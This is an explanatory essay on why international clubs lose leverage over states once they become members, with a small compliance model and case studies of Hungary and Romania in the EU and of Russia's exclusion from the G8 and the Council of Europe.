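# Suspension, expulsion and the loss of leverage after states join international clubs

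## Why a club's leverage falls once a state is inside

States form clubs to share benefits that they can deny to outsiders, such as a common market or a seat at a summit. While a country is waiting to join, the members have leverage over it, meaning they can change what it does by granting or withholding something it wants. They usually do this through conditionality, which makes a benefit depend on the country meeting stated conditions. Accession, the process by which the club admits the country, gives it the benefits of membership. After that, the members can only threaten to take those benefits away, which is harder for them to do and easier for the country to ignore.

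Hungary is the usual example. It met the European Union (EU) conditions on democracy and the rule of law and joined in May 2004 with seven other former Eastern Bloc countries, an accession round that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier examine in *The Europeanization of Central and Eastern Europe*. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 52.7 per cent of the vote and two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to pass a new constitution alone. According to Sedelmeier's *Anchoring Democracy from Above* (2014), the government also used that majority to weaken the constitutional court, fill public institutions with loyalists whose terms would outlast the parliament, change the electoral law and prevent any later majority smaller than two thirds from changing some of its policies. In his reading, none of this formally violated the rule of law, though it went against basic principles of democratic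 competition.

Joining the EU did not by itself make Hungary backslide (backsliding is the weakening of democracy or the rule of law by a government in office). Six years passed between accession and Orbán's victory in 2010. But Orbán had also been prime minister from 1998 to 2002, while Hungary was still negotiating to join, and had attempted nothing on this scale. The comparison is imperfect because he had no two-thirds majority then. The possible penalty had certainly weakened by 2010, though, because the EU could have kept Hungary out in 2000 but ten years later had only its much weaker sanctions against members.

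### Losing a seat and losing a benefit

Many clubs are international organisations in the legal sense. Mańko (2023), in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*, quotes a common definition under which states create such organisations, usually by treaty, and each has at least one organ and a will distinct from that of its members. The word "club" is broader. The G8 had no founding treaty, but it was still a club because its leaders could decline to invite one of their number.

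A club can respond to a breach by suspending the member, which temporarily removes some or all of its rights but leaves it in the club. The club can also expel the member, which ends its membership. In a withdrawal, the member itself decides to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, treat voluntary withdrawal and forced suspension as forms of exit and argue that both follow a common logic. The difference still matters for leverage, because a state that can leave on its own terms has less to fear from expulsion.

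All of these measures affect a state's seat, but members can also leave the seat alone and stop a revocable benefit, meaning a good that they supply over time and can cut off, such as money or market access. Hungary kept its vote in the EU's Council during the years when the EU held back part of its funds. The Council approved the release of €4.2 billion of that money in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). The European Parliament had opened a separate procedure in 2018 that could take away Hungary's vote. A further vote in the Parliament was still pending in December 2026, according to Gondola's *A Patrióták a Magyarországgal szembeni 7-es cikk szerinti eljárás azonnali lezárását követelik* (2026).

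### A model of the drop

Simple arithmetic helps separate the reasons leverage falls. Suppose membership is worth *b* a year to a government, and following the club's rules means giving up *c* a year, in power as well as money. The government values next year's benefits at a fraction *d* of this year's. If it breaks the rules, the club removes it a year later with probability *q*. A removed state can replace a share *s* of what it has lost with a substitute.

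The candidate cannot join without reforming, so if it has no substitute for membership, it reforms as long as *c* is below *b*.

A member is in a different position, because *b* keeps arriving for at least another year whatever it does. Breaking the rules saves *c* now. The price comes later and may never come: with probability *q* the state loses *b* and gets *sb* of it back elsewhere, a net loss of (1 − *s*)*b*, which it then discounts by *d*. So it keeps complying only if

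*c* ≤ *q*(1 − *s*)*db*.

If *b* = 10, *c* = 6 and *d* = 0.9, the candidate gives up 6 to get 10, so it joins. Once it is inside, if it has no substitute for membership (*s* = 0), the right-hand side is 9*q*, and it complies only if *q* is at least two thirds. An even chance of removal is too low, because the expected loss is 4.5 and the saving from breach is 6. If the state can replace half of what it would lose (*s* = 0.5), the right-hand side can never exceed 4.5, and the state breaches even if removal is certain. With these numbers, the club cannot secure compliance through the threat of removal once the substitute is worth more than a third of membership.

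The example with *s* = 0.5 assumes that the substitute became available only after entry. Had it been available from the start, the candidate would have compared *c* with (1 − *s*)*b*, which is 5, and stayed out. In that case, the highest cost a candidate will bear is (1 − *s*)*b*, and the highest cost a member will bear is *qd*(1 − *s*)*b*. A club can do little about how patient a government is, but it has more influence over *q*, and sometimes over *s*.

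The formula also counts only one year's loss, so it understates the penalty if removal is permanent. Complying is worth 4 a year, or 40 in present value if it continues forever. A government with no substitute that breaches every year until the club expels it can expect 10/(0.1 + 0.9*q*), which falls to 40 when *q* is one sixth. Permanent expulsion therefore deters at a much lower probability than a year's suspension does. But it does not deter a state with a good substitute, because with *s* = 0.5 the state gets 5 a year outside without complying and nets 4 a year inside if it complies.

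The weakest part of the model is probably its treatment of *q* as a fixed number. Removal also harms the club, and the other members decide whether to accept that harm. Sedelmeier (2016), in *Political safeguards against democratic backsliding in the EU*, describes governments that worry about their own sovereignty, dislike isolating a colleague and expect an alienated government to make joint decisions harder. Party loyalty also matters. The centre-right group in the European Parliament opposed sanctions against Hungary, where its own ally governed, but was ready to consider them against a centre-left government in Romania. By 2021, however, the EU had begun to impose material sanctions on Hungary and Poland. Sedelmeier (2024), in *Sanctioning democratic backsliding in the European Union*, gives two reasons for this change. Backsliding had become an issue for voters in other member states,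 and the offending governments had started to disrupt common EU policies. *q* rose because inaction had become more harmful to the other members.

The model leaves out voters. They may punish a government more for losing benefits they already enjoy than for failing to win new ones, which would make a member easier to deter than the formula implies. But they may also rally behind a government under sanctions. The diplomatic sanctions that the other members imposed on Austria in 2000, after a radical-right party entered its government, raised that government's support at home. A government that has already bent the electoral law and the media in its favour also has less to fear from angry voters.

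The model also leaves out shame and habit, which no value of *q* can represent. Some governments comply because breaking the rules would embarrass them or because following the rules has become routine. Political scientists disagree about how much of compliance these motives explain.

### Material incentives and social pressure

On one account, governments comply when they gain more than they lose by doing so. In *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, Schimmelfennig (2005) treats the spread of democratic norms in Central and Eastern Europe as a process of reinforcement, which succeeds or fails depending on what governments gain and lose, internationally and at home, over a long period. He argues that the conditions for entering the EU and NATO were necessary for lasting compliance in countries that had been violating those norms. The model above is another version of this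 account.

The rival account starts from social pressure. A government may change course because others persuade it that certain conduct is right for a member of the community, or because it minds being shamed in front of them. Social pressure should work best on a leader who is new to international politics and attached to the club. It also helps if the demands look legitimate, which is more likely when the club argues its case before issuing orders, its members agree, and an outside body backs the demands. In Europe that body is often the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers attached to the Council of Europe.

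If reform depended only on material incentives, the new members should have begun to backslide soon after 2004. The evidence that they did is mixed. Early studies found at worst a slowdown in reform after entry. *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe*, which uses data on 27 countries from 1995 to 2012, finds that the vast majority of the post-communist countries that joined the EU suffered substantial reversals in controlling corruption after accession. Both findings could be right, since controlling corruption is only one part of reform and perhaps the part that politicians have most to lose from. The same study finds that public support for the EU, together with pro-EU opposition parties in parliament, was enough to make up for the lost incentive. That support is also a kind of incentive, but it comes from voters rather than Brussels. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* tests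 the material-incentives explanation on the years after accession and finds that it generally holds up, but that it depends crucially on the incentives being credible.

### Hungary and Romania, 2012–13

Hungary and Romania offer a closer test because the EU confronted both at almost the same time. In *Anchoring Democracy from Above*, Sedelmeier compares what the EU asked of each government in 2012 and early 2013, what pressure it could apply, and how each responded.

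In Hungary the EU objected to a few laws and left the larger structure alone. One was a new media law, which set up a Media Council of five members, all Fidesz supporters, on nine-year terms. The council could fine outlets heavily for coverage it judged unbalanced. The European Commission, the EU's executive, criticised the law and then settled for an exchange of letters in which the government promised to soften it. Later the Media Council withdrew the frequency of Klubradio, the country's main independent radio station. The Commission objected but had no EU law to act on. A Budapest court kept the station on the air for the time being.

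The Commission did have a legal basis for acting on three other matters. In January 2012 it opened infringement procedures, which can end with the European Court of Justice fining a member state. One concerned the retirement age of judges, which the government had cut from 70 to 62, making room for new, loyal judges. The others concerned the independence of the data protection authority and of the central bank. Hungary was under extra pressure over the central bank because it wanted €15–20 billion in financial assistance, and in December 2011 the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had both made the talks depend on restoring the bank's independence. By April 2012 the Commission was satisfied with the changes to the bank's status. The cases on the judges and the data authority went to court and were still running in early 2013, although the government had agreed to comply with the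 judgments.

Romania's crisis was shorter. Victor Ponta's centre-left coalition won control of parliament in May 2012 and in July suspended the centre-right president, Traian Băsescu. A referendum had to confirm the impeachment, and the government used an emergency ordinance to abolish the rule that half the electorate must take part. It also weakened the constitutional court, which might have objected. On 12 July the presidents of the Commission and of the European Council each met Ponta in Brussels. He left with a list of eleven demands, covering judicial independence, the turnout rule and the control of corruption, and quickly said he was willing to meet them. Most of those who voted in the referendum wanted Băsescu removed, but only 46 per cent of the electorate took part, and Ponta accepted that the impeachment had failed.

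The record on corruption was worse. By January 2013 the Commission was complaining that people under investigation had become ministers and members of parliament. The table is based on Sedelmeier's scoring of the cases.

| Issue | Pressure beyond public criticism | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary: media law | None | Minor changes |
| Hungary: central bank | Threat of fines; loan talks | Complied |
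| Hungary: data protection authority | Threat of fines | Complied by steps |
| Hungary: judges' retirement age | Threat of fines | Complied by steps |
| Romania: independence of the courts | Extended EU monitoring; entry to Schengen | Complied |
| Romania: referendum turnout rule | Extended EU monitoring; entry to Schengen | Complied |
| Romania: corruption control | Extended EU monitoring; entry to Schengen | Complied in part |

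The pattern within Hungary supports the material account. Criticism alone achieved almost nothing, the threat of fines brought slow compliance, and fines together with a loan brought the fastest compliance. Romania's partial failure also fits, since clean government was arguably the demand that would have hurt Ponta's coalition most.

The difference between the two countries is harder to explain, because every factor made Romania easier to pressure. Ponta was 39 and new to diplomacy, in a country where both politicians and the public wanted to be seen as good Europeans. Orbán was a veteran who won support at home by attacking Brussels. "Hungarians will not live as foreigners dictate", he declared in March 2012. Social pressure therefore had much better prospects in Romania. But Romania also wanted something Hungary already had, membership of Schengen, the area of travel without border checks.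 Any existing member could veto its entry, and after the crisis Germany and France joined the governments that were making their consent depend on Romania's conduct. Romania was in the EU but still a candidate for Schengen, which gave existing members the kind of leverage they had held before it joined the EU.

Sedelmeier leaves open two interpretations. The cautious one is that the EU can reverse backsliding without its heaviest sanctions only where social and material pressure are both strong, which will be rare. The more hopeful one is that social pressure might be enough on its own. He supports this by noting that the threat to keep Romania out of Schengen predated the crisis and had not produced the intended reforms. Backing down over the impeachment would not have got Romania into Schengen either, because entry also required progress on corruption. The monitoring carried stigma but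 few material consequences.

By 2016 Sedelmeier had moved towards the hopeful reading and cited Romania as proof that the EU can have influence without material leverage. That seems too strong. In the same article he concedes that material pressure was in the background, and that Ponta's breaches were a matter of expediency, which the government could abandon without losing power. In the terms of the model, *c* was small, so little pressure was needed. Because Romania faced both social and material pressure, we cannot tell from this one case which of the two made the government back down. Romania does show that a member can back down quickly when it has little at stake.

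Neither kind of pressure is likely to work on a government whose survival depends on the breach, and this was true even before accession. Sedelmeier gives the examples of Slovakia under Vladimír Mečiar and Croatia under Franjo Tuđman, whose governments preferred to stay outside the EU rather than give up the practices that kept them in office. For them *c* was larger than *b*. Conditionality helped to sustain reform in such countries after voters had removed the old government, but it did not decide those elections. Hungary also changed course only after an election. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 138 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). The new government says it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation by the time the money was released.

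In 2016 Sedelmeier suggested threatening less and more precisely. A government will not dismantle the whole system that keeps it in power, however large the penalty, but it might give up one part, such as its control of the media, to avoid a specified loss of funds.

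## Russia and the G8, 2014 to 2026

The Group of Eight (G8) was a yearly meeting of the leaders of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Canada and Russia, with ministers' meetings in between. It had no charter, secretariat or budget, and no rule on removing a member. The members took turns chairing the group and hosting the summit. A seat brought prestige and regular access to seven other leaders, but no loans or trade rights, so the other members had no funds they could threaten to withhold from Russia.

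The group had started in the 1970s as a forum for large industrialised democracies, and Russia in the 1990s was a poor fit. The seven members let it in anyway, in what the Financial Times later called a goodwill gesture to a post-communist country. They wanted to help President Boris Yeltsin against his rivals at home and to make NATO's expansion into Central Europe easier for him to accept. Unlike the EU with its candidates, they did not give him a list of reforms to complete first. They therefore made little use of the period before admission, when a club normally has most leverage.

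The date of Russia's entry is uncertain. MPR News' *Putin's out of the club for now* (2014) counted 20 years of participation, the Financial Times counts from 1997, and The Moscow Times (2014) gives 1998. All three dates are defensible, because Yeltsin joined the political talks in 1994 and most of the summit in 1997, and Russia became a full member in 1998. There was no accession treaty to settle the matter. Russia gained mostly status from joining. It hosted the summit in St Petersburg in 2006 and was due to host again in Sochi in June 2014, but the finance ministers of the other seven kept meeting without it.

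### March 2014

Russian troops took control of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea, at the end of February 2014. On 2 March the leaders of the other seven G8 countries suspended preparations for the G8 summit in Sochi "for the time being", the Kyiv Post reported. According to the G7 Research Group's list of commitments, they warned on 12 March that they would take further action, individually and collectively, if Russia annexed Crimea. Russia annexed it on 18 March.

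On 24 March, Barack Obama convened the G7 leaders during a nuclear security summit in The Hague. The meeting lasted 90 minutes, Daily Sabah (2014) reported. In *The Hague Declaration* (2014), the leaders suspended their participation in the G8 "until Russia changes course" and until the G8 could again have "a meaningful discussion". They announced that they would meet as the G7 in Brussels in June instead of going to Sochi, and they told their foreign ministers not to attend a meeting in Moscow in April.

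The seven had suspended their own participation rather than Russia's membership. They had no procedure for suspending Russia, but any of them could decline to attend, and once all seven had declined, there was no G8 for Russia to belong to. They didn't need a hearing, a legal ground or a vote that Russia could block, and they acted within six days of the annexation. The Council of Europe, which has a written statute, did not expel Russia until 2022.

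The condition for return was much less useful. The leaders wrote most of it on 2 March, when they were only boycotting preparations for one summit, and added the words about changing course in their warning of 12 March. They reused the wording on 24 March, although Russia had annexed Crimea in the meantime. Before the annexation, changing course could have meant sending the troops back to their bases. Afterwards it might have meant giving up Crimea, or only leaving the rest of Ukraine alone. The leaders set no deadline or review date and did not say who would decide whether Russia had done enough.

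This vagueness had some merit, since it left the other seven members free to readmit Russia one day without first settling who owned Crimea. But it also left Russia with no specific step it could take to regain its seat.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who was also in The Hague, said, "We are not clinging to this format." In June the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was a little warmer, saying that Russia was not considering a return but would discuss one if its partners sent signals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Not Plotting Return to G8, Putin Spokesman Says* (2014).

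In January 2017, Batchelor reported in *Russia announces plan to permanently leave G8 group of industrialised nations* (2017) that Russia was leaving the group permanently. The announcement seems to have consisted of remarks by Peskov. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, quoted him as saying that involvement in the G8 was "not being discussed in Moscow in any way" and that Vladimir Putin's priority was now the G20, a wider group that includes China and India.

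Later accounts make Russia's departure from the G8 sound more official than it was. According to UnHerd (2025), Russia formally withdrew in 2017, though there was no treaty to renounce and no office to notify. NV's *Germany says ‘no’ to Russia’s return to G8* (2025) states that the other members expelled Russia in June 2014. Suspension, expulsion and withdrawal are hard to tell apart in a club without rules, which suited Russia because it could present a penalty as its own decision.

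### Whether the exclusion worked

The exclusion did not make Russia change course. Russia kept Crimea, backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine that spring and invaded the whole country in 2022. It probably valued a G8 seat much less than Crimea. The low chance of removal, which greatly weakens the EU's threats, cannot explain Russia's conduct. By mid-March the seven had already stopped preparing for the Sochi summit and had warned of further action, so Russia had good reason to expect exclusion when it annexed Crimea.

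Russia also had substitutes for the G8. It stayed in the G20, and Putin went to its Brisbane summit in November 2014. Russia put more effort into BRICS, its group with Brazil, India, China and South Africa, whose leaders had agreed in July 2014 to set up a development bank. It hosted the BRICS summit in 2015 and again in 2024, after the group had taken in new members. Neither group gave Putin the small meetings with the American president and the main European leaders that he had in the G8, but both made it harder to describe Russia as isolated.

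Peskov continues to say that Russia does not miss the G8. In June 2025 he called the G7 "very bleak and rather ineffective" compared with the G20, according to TASS's *G7 now appears bleak, ineffective compared to G20*. But the spokesman of an excluded government would say that whatever it felt, and on the same day he also called the exclusion "a huge mistake", which is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of the group. Russia's conduct is better evidence, since there is no public sign that it ever offered a concession to get back in.

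The economic sanctions of 2014 were separate from the loss of Russia's G8 seat, though accounts of that year often mention them together. In March the United States and the EU froze the assets of selected Russians and barred them from travelling. From July they restricted the access of Russian state banks, oil companies and arms makers to Western finance and technology. Unlike the loss of the seat, these sanctions cost Russia money, and together with a fall in the oil price they contributed to its recession in 2015.

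The sanctions also had clearer terms than the exclusion. In March 2015 EU leaders tied the length of the main economic restrictions to the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire deals for eastern Ukraine, so Russia knew what the EU wanted. Russia stayed in Crimea despite both measures, and because they overlapped, we cannot say how much either restrained it elsewhere in Ukraine.

On another view, the suspension was meant to keep a like-minded group intact rather than to reverse the annexation. Ben Rhodes, then Obama's deputy national security adviser, told reporters before the Hague meeting that while Russia was flagrantly violating international law there was "no need for the G-7 to engage with Russia", according to Time's *World Leaders Cancel G-8 Summit in Russia After Ukraine Crisis*. The declaration also refers to the "shared beliefs and shared responsibilities" that had brought the group together.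 If so, the suspension should be judged by what the seven did next. They coordinated sanctions in 2014. After the full invasion of February 2022, they capped the price of Russian oil, banned Russian diamonds and agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion against the earnings of frozen Russian assets. It is hard to imagine them planning these measures at a summit that Putin attended.

This is a good account of what the exclusion did for the other seven members, but it is less convincing about what they wanted at the time, since they made their own return to the G8 depend on Russia's behaviour. They could also have met without Russia while keeping the G8, as their finance ministers had always done.

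Donald Trump takes the opposite view. He has said that the conflict in Ukraine could have been avoided had Russia stayed in the G8, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп считает, что исключение России из G8 сделало группу менее влиятельной* (2026). But Russia was a member when it fought Georgia in 2008 and when it seized Crimea, three months before it was due to host the summit.

### Proposals to readmit Russia

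Trump first asked for Russia's return in June 2018, on his way to the G7 summit in Quebec. Giuseppe Conte, Italy's new prime minister, was the only other leader to support him. Peskov replied that Russia was focused on other formats, according to Sputnik's *Kremlin on Trump's Call for Russia's G8 Return* (2018). In 2020, when the United States held the chair, Trump wanted to invite Putin to the summit as a guest. Britain and Canada objected, and the leaders did not meet in person that year. Trump raised the subject again at the 2025 summit in Canada. Peskov agreed that excluding Russia had been a mistake but added that the G8 had "lost its relevance for us", according to TASS's *Kremlin agrees with Trump that Russia’s exclusion from G8 was mistake* (2025).

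The most detailed offer came in November 2025, in an American draft for ending the war (Axios, *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan*, 2025). Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff wrote it after consulting Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy. Point 13 would have lifted sanctions in stages and case by case, set up long-term economic cooperation between the United States and Russia, and invited Russia to rejoin the G8. Under point 10, Russia would have lost all the benefits of the deal if it invaded Ukraine again. On paper, Russia could therefore keep its seat only if it did not invade again, and the Hague Declaration had stated no such condition. But under point 21, the United States would also have accepted the annexation that led to Russia's suspension, by recognising Crimea as *de facto* Russian.

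The United States could not bring Russia back into the G8 on its own. *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the plan assigned tasks to NATO, the World Bank and the G8 before any of them had agreed. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said on 23 November that he saw no willingness among the other six G7 members to readmit Russia, and that reviving the G8 would need full consensus. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had said much the same the day before.

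On the day Merz spoke, Reuters obtained a counter-proposal by Britain, France and Germany that kept the clause. Reuters' *Full text of European counter-proposal to US Ukraine peace plan* includes the line "Russia to be invited back into the G8". The three governments had gone through the American draft point by point, deleting the point about NATO expansion and rewriting the one on frozen assets, so they probably kept the G8 clause deliberately. Perhaps they thought it a minor concession, since it would apply only after a settlement on terms that Russia was unlikely to accept. If so, Merz was refusing only an immediate return. Even so, Russia could reasonably have concluded that the European refusal was negotiable.

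Outside experts disagreed about whether the clause belonged in a peace plan. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center objected that Russia's place in the world economy lies outside a settlement between Moscow and Kyiv. A commentary from the Atlantic Council argued that readmission should depend on terms that preserve Ukraine's unity and security, because Russia lost the seat over its actions in Ukraine. The second approach makes more sense if the aim is leverage, since Russia would finally know what it had to do to regain the seat.

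The 20 points that Volodymyr Zelensky presented that December do not mention the G8 (Meduza, *20 points to peace*, 2025). The clause may have survived in another document. *US revised 27-point peace plan drops ban on Ukraine’s Nato membership* (Aris, 2025) reports that the Americans had by then split their plan into four documents, including a 12-point agreement between the United States and Russia, but does not give the content of those 12 points. *Russia offers Washington business in exchange for war in the Dmitriev package* (Aris, 2026) reports that Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, met Putin again on 5 September 2026 and left without a deal.

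As of December 2026, Russia is still outside the group. On 26 November Trump called the G8 a more powerful format than the G7 and complained that at G7 meetings "they discuss only Russia", according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). Lavrov says Russia has no need to return.

Trump has had more success with the G20, which Russia never left. The United States chairs the group this year and has invited Putin to the summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, objected that his presence could legitimise Russia's return to international forums during the war, according to h.ua's *Трамп про Росію в G8 і запрошення Путіну на саміт G20* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump expects Putin to skip Miami G20 despite White House invitation* (2026) reported that Trump said on 4 December he did not expect Putin to come. Peskov recommends the G20, but Putin last attended one of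 its summits in 2019.

Trump's campaign to restore Russia's seat has not succeeded, but it has probably made the loss matter less to Russia. A government that values each year's benefits at 0.9 of the previous year's will treat the permanent loss of a seat as a loss of ten times its yearly value. If the same government sees a one-in-five chance each year that the others will readmit it without concessions, the expected loss falls to about 3.6 times the yearly value, so it has less reason to offer anything and more reason to wait. The true chance for Russia is surely lower, because any one of the other six can refuse. But Trump has also given Putin part of what the G8 used to provide, which is access to its most powerful member. The two met in Alaska in August 2025 and again in November 2026.

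The United States is due to chair the G7 in 2027 and could invite Putin as a guest. The other six could stay away, as the seven did in 2014, but they would then be boycotting the United States as well as Russia.

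## Russia in the Council of Europe, from lost voting rights to expulsion

Unlike the G8, the Council of Europe had written rules for removing a member, yet it removed Russia eight years later than the G8 did. The Council is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949 by ten western European countries, and now has 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, although two EU bodies have very similar names. Several of its members, including Turkey, Switzerland and Georgia, have never joined the EU.

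Governments sit on the Committee of Ministers, which takes the Council's binding decisions. National parliaments send delegations to the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which passes resolutions and elects the Secretary General and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. People who believe a member state has violated their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights can bring a case against it there once they have exhausted the national courts. The court's judgments are binding, and the Committee of Ministers checks that states carry them out.

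The main benefit of membership therefore goes to a country's residents, who can sue their government, while the government gets some prestige and a say in European affairs. In the earlier model, *b* is small for a government that abuses its people, and expulsion would free it from a court that keeps ruling against it.

Russia applied to join in 1992. Lawyers who examined its legal system for the Assembly in 1994 concluded that it did not meet the Council's standards, and in 1995 the Assembly halted the application for some months because of the war in Chechnya. The rules allow the Committee of Ministers to invite a state that it considers "able and willing" to respect human rights and the rule of law. In January 1996 the Assembly voted for admission by 164 to 35, relying more on Russia's willingness, expressed in a long list of promises, than on its ability to meet the standards. Russia joined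 that February. One promise was to ratify, within three years, the protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime. Russia stopped executing people but never ratified the protocol.

### The rules on removal

Article 3 of the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949) requires every member to accept the rule of law and human rights and to cooperate sincerely in the Council's work. Article 7 allows a member to withdraw by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of that year, or at the end of the following year if given in the last three months.

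Article 8 deals with serious violations of Article 3. The Committee of Ministers may suspend the state's rights of representation and ask it to withdraw. If the state refuses, the Committee may end its membership from a date it chooses. Such a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of all members, so one friendly government cannot block it. Admitting a state takes two thirds of all members, so on paper expelling a state is slightly easier than admitting one.

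Members can also lose their representation for not paying their dues. Article 9 gives the Committee that power, and in 1994 the ministers agreed to use it, barring exceptional circumstances, once a state had failed to pay all or most of what it owed for two years.

In 2000 the Assembly wrote into its rules of procedure a power of its own to penalise national delegations. Each year it ratifies the delegations' credentials, confirming that their members may take their seats. Thirty members from five delegations can challenge a delegation's credentials by arguing that its country has seriously violated the Council's principles or persistently broken its commitments. The Assembly could then refuse the credentials, or accept them but take away some of the delegation's rights. It took away Russia's vote in this way from April 2000 to January 2001 because of abuses in Chechnya.

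In *With or Without You*, Steininger (2021) calls this an irregular form of suspension because nothing in the Statute clearly authorises it. She compares it with what happened in 1974, when the United Nations General Assembly refused South Africa's credentials after attempts to expel the country through the Security Council had failed. In Strasbourg, too, parliamentarians could act while governments hesitated, but they could only affect a state's place in the Assembly. The state's minister kept a seat on the Committee, and the court went on hearing cases against the state.

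### Lost votes and unpaid dues, 2014 to 2019

On 10 April 2014, three weeks after Russia annexed Crimea, the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights until the end of the year. It also barred the Russians from its leading bodies and from observing elections. The vote was 145 to 21, with 22 abstentions. All four Armenian delegates and four of Turkey's nine voted against, RFE/RL reported, and the Russians boycotted the debate.

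PACE could have refused the credentials altogether, but it explained in *Reconsideration on substantive grounds of the previously ratified credentials* (2014) that this would make dialogue impossible and that its members wanted to confront the Russians face to face. It reserved the right to annul the credentials later if Russia did not de-escalate and reverse the annexation.

In January 2015 the Assembly renewed the sanctions by 160 votes to 42, with 11 abstentions. It offered to reconsider some of them in April if Russia had made "marked and measurable progress", according to Kyiv Post's *PACE suspends Russian delegation's voting rights until April*. The Assembly had chosen the milder penalty to keep talking to the Russian delegation, but the delegation stayed away, and from 2016 it stopped submitting credentials.

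The dispute had done little harm to either side before 30 June 2017, when Russia's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending payment until the Assembly restored the delegation's rights fully and unconditionally. Russia was one of the five largest contributors and owed about €33 million a year, roughly 7 per cent of the budget. Its officials later demanded that the Assembly abolish challenges on grounds of principle, and they talked of leaving the Council.

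Russia was now putting pressure on the Council by withholding its dues, a benefit that a member can revoke. The two-year rule on unpaid dues made the Council's position worse. By June 2019 the Committee of Ministers would have to either suspend Russia from the Committee's meetings, which might drive Russia out for good, or ignore its own rule.

The Assembly first tried to change its procedures in 2018. Petra De Sutter, a Belgian member, proposed making challenges harder to bring and protecting every delegation's right to vote for judges and senior officials. Ukraine, Georgia and the Baltic states called this appeasement. In October the Assembly sent the proposal back to committee by 99 votes to 79, with 16 abstentions, as Panorama.am's *PACE refers controversial draft resolution over Russia back to committee* (2018) reported.

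In May 2019 the member governments, meeting in Helsinki as the Committee of Ministers, promised a new joint procedure for serious violations. They also said they would welcome all delegations at the Assembly's June session, which was due to elect a Secretary General and several judges. In June the Assembly changed its rules so that a challenge to credentials could no longer take away a delegation's right to vote, speak or be represented. Russia then submitted its credentials. Ukrainian and Georgian members challenged them, but the Assembly ratified them by 116 votes to 62, with 15 abstentions, according to Ukrinform's *PACE ratifies credentials of Russian delegation*. The Assembly also rejected amendments that would have imposed some sanctions, though it repeated its earlier demands over Ukraine. Russia resumed its budget contributions that summer while still holding Crimea.

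### Whether Russia should have come back

The main argument for readmission was that if Russia left the Council, about 145 million people would lose the right to bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and many of them had no better alternative. Russia usually paid the compensation that the court awarded, even when it did not change the underlying law. The German government wanted Russia to stay, as did Russian human rights groups, which had more at stake.

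Critics replied that Russia had bought its way back. The legal scholar Lize Glas titled her account of the episode "Russia Left, Threatened and Won". The order of events supports her. Between 2015 and 2019 Russia met none of the Assembly's conditions, but it stopped paying its contributions and threatened to leave.

The Council also had a legal reason to give way. In September 2018 its lawyers advised that the Assembly could restrict a delegation's part in internal business, such as observing elections, but could not by itself bar a member state from electing judges. The Committee of Ministers could have removed this obstacle by suspending Russia under Article 8, but it chose to restore Russia's rights instead.

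I think the supporters were right about the court, which Russians could use for three more years. If they also expected any influence over the Russian government, I think they were wrong. In January 2021, after the authorities jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, members of the Assembly challenged Russia's credentials again. A Russian delegate warned that the whole delegation would walk out, as it had in 2014, and the Assembly ratified the credentials without sanctions. The next month the court ordered Russia to release Navalny, and Russia refused.

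The sums were also small for the other governments. Split among the 46 other members at the time, €33 million a year comes to about €700,000 each. When Russia stopped contributing for good in 2022, the others covered the gap. If they had done so in 2017, Russia could only have threatened to leave. That was the stronger threat, though, because other governments could not give Russians a substitute for the court.

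### The complementary joint procedure

The procedure promised in Helsinki came into being in early 2020. It is meant to return a state to compliance by agreement, with expulsion as the last stage.

1. The Committee of Ministers, the Assembly or the Secretary General starts it. The Committee needs a two-thirds majority. In the Assembly, a fifth of the members must sign a motion, and they must come from at least three political groups and fifteen national delegations. A recommendation to proceed then needs two thirds of the votes cast and the support of at least a third of all members.
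2. Within four weeks, the President of the Assembly, the chair of the Committee and the Secretary General visit the country together. The Assembly debates their report, and the Committee decides whether to continue.
3. If it does, the Secretary General has eight weeks to draw up a roadmap of specific actions with deadlines, which both the Assembly and the Committee must adopt.
4. The state normally has nine months to carry out the roadmap.
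5. If it fails, the Assembly prepares a report, and the Committee decides by a two-thirds majority whether to use Article 8.

The roadmap is the best part of the procedure because it would give a government a list of steps and a deadline, which the G7 never gave Russia. The procedure takes about a year, so it is better suited to a government that is dismantling its courts than to one that is invading a neighbour.

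But someone still has to start the procedure, and Steininger doubts that governments will, because it requires high majorities and is expensive. She would have preferred an automatic trigger. For instance, the Committee would have to at least hold a debate if a state defied the court after formal proceedings over its failure to carry out a judgment. As adopted, the procedure gives the court no role. She also argues that the Council had not suspended Russia under the Statute because of a lack of political will, more than any gap in the rules, and what happened next supports her view.

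### Expulsion in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day the Committee of Ministers used Article 8, without the joint procedure, to suspend Russia's rights of representation in both the Committee and the Assembly. The suspension did not affect the court, which kept its Russian judge, as The Moscow Times reported in *Council of Europe Suspends Russia Over Ukraine Invasion*. *The Closing Door in Strasbourg*, a legal commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, predicted that Russia would probably withdraw before anyone could expel it.

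On 15 March Russia gave notice of withdrawal, and its foreign ministry complained that EU and NATO countries had turned the Council into an "anti-Russia policy tool". The same day, the Assembly voted 216 to none, with three abstentions, to call for Russia's removal. On 16 March the Committee ended Russia's membership with immediate effect, the first expulsion in the Council's history.

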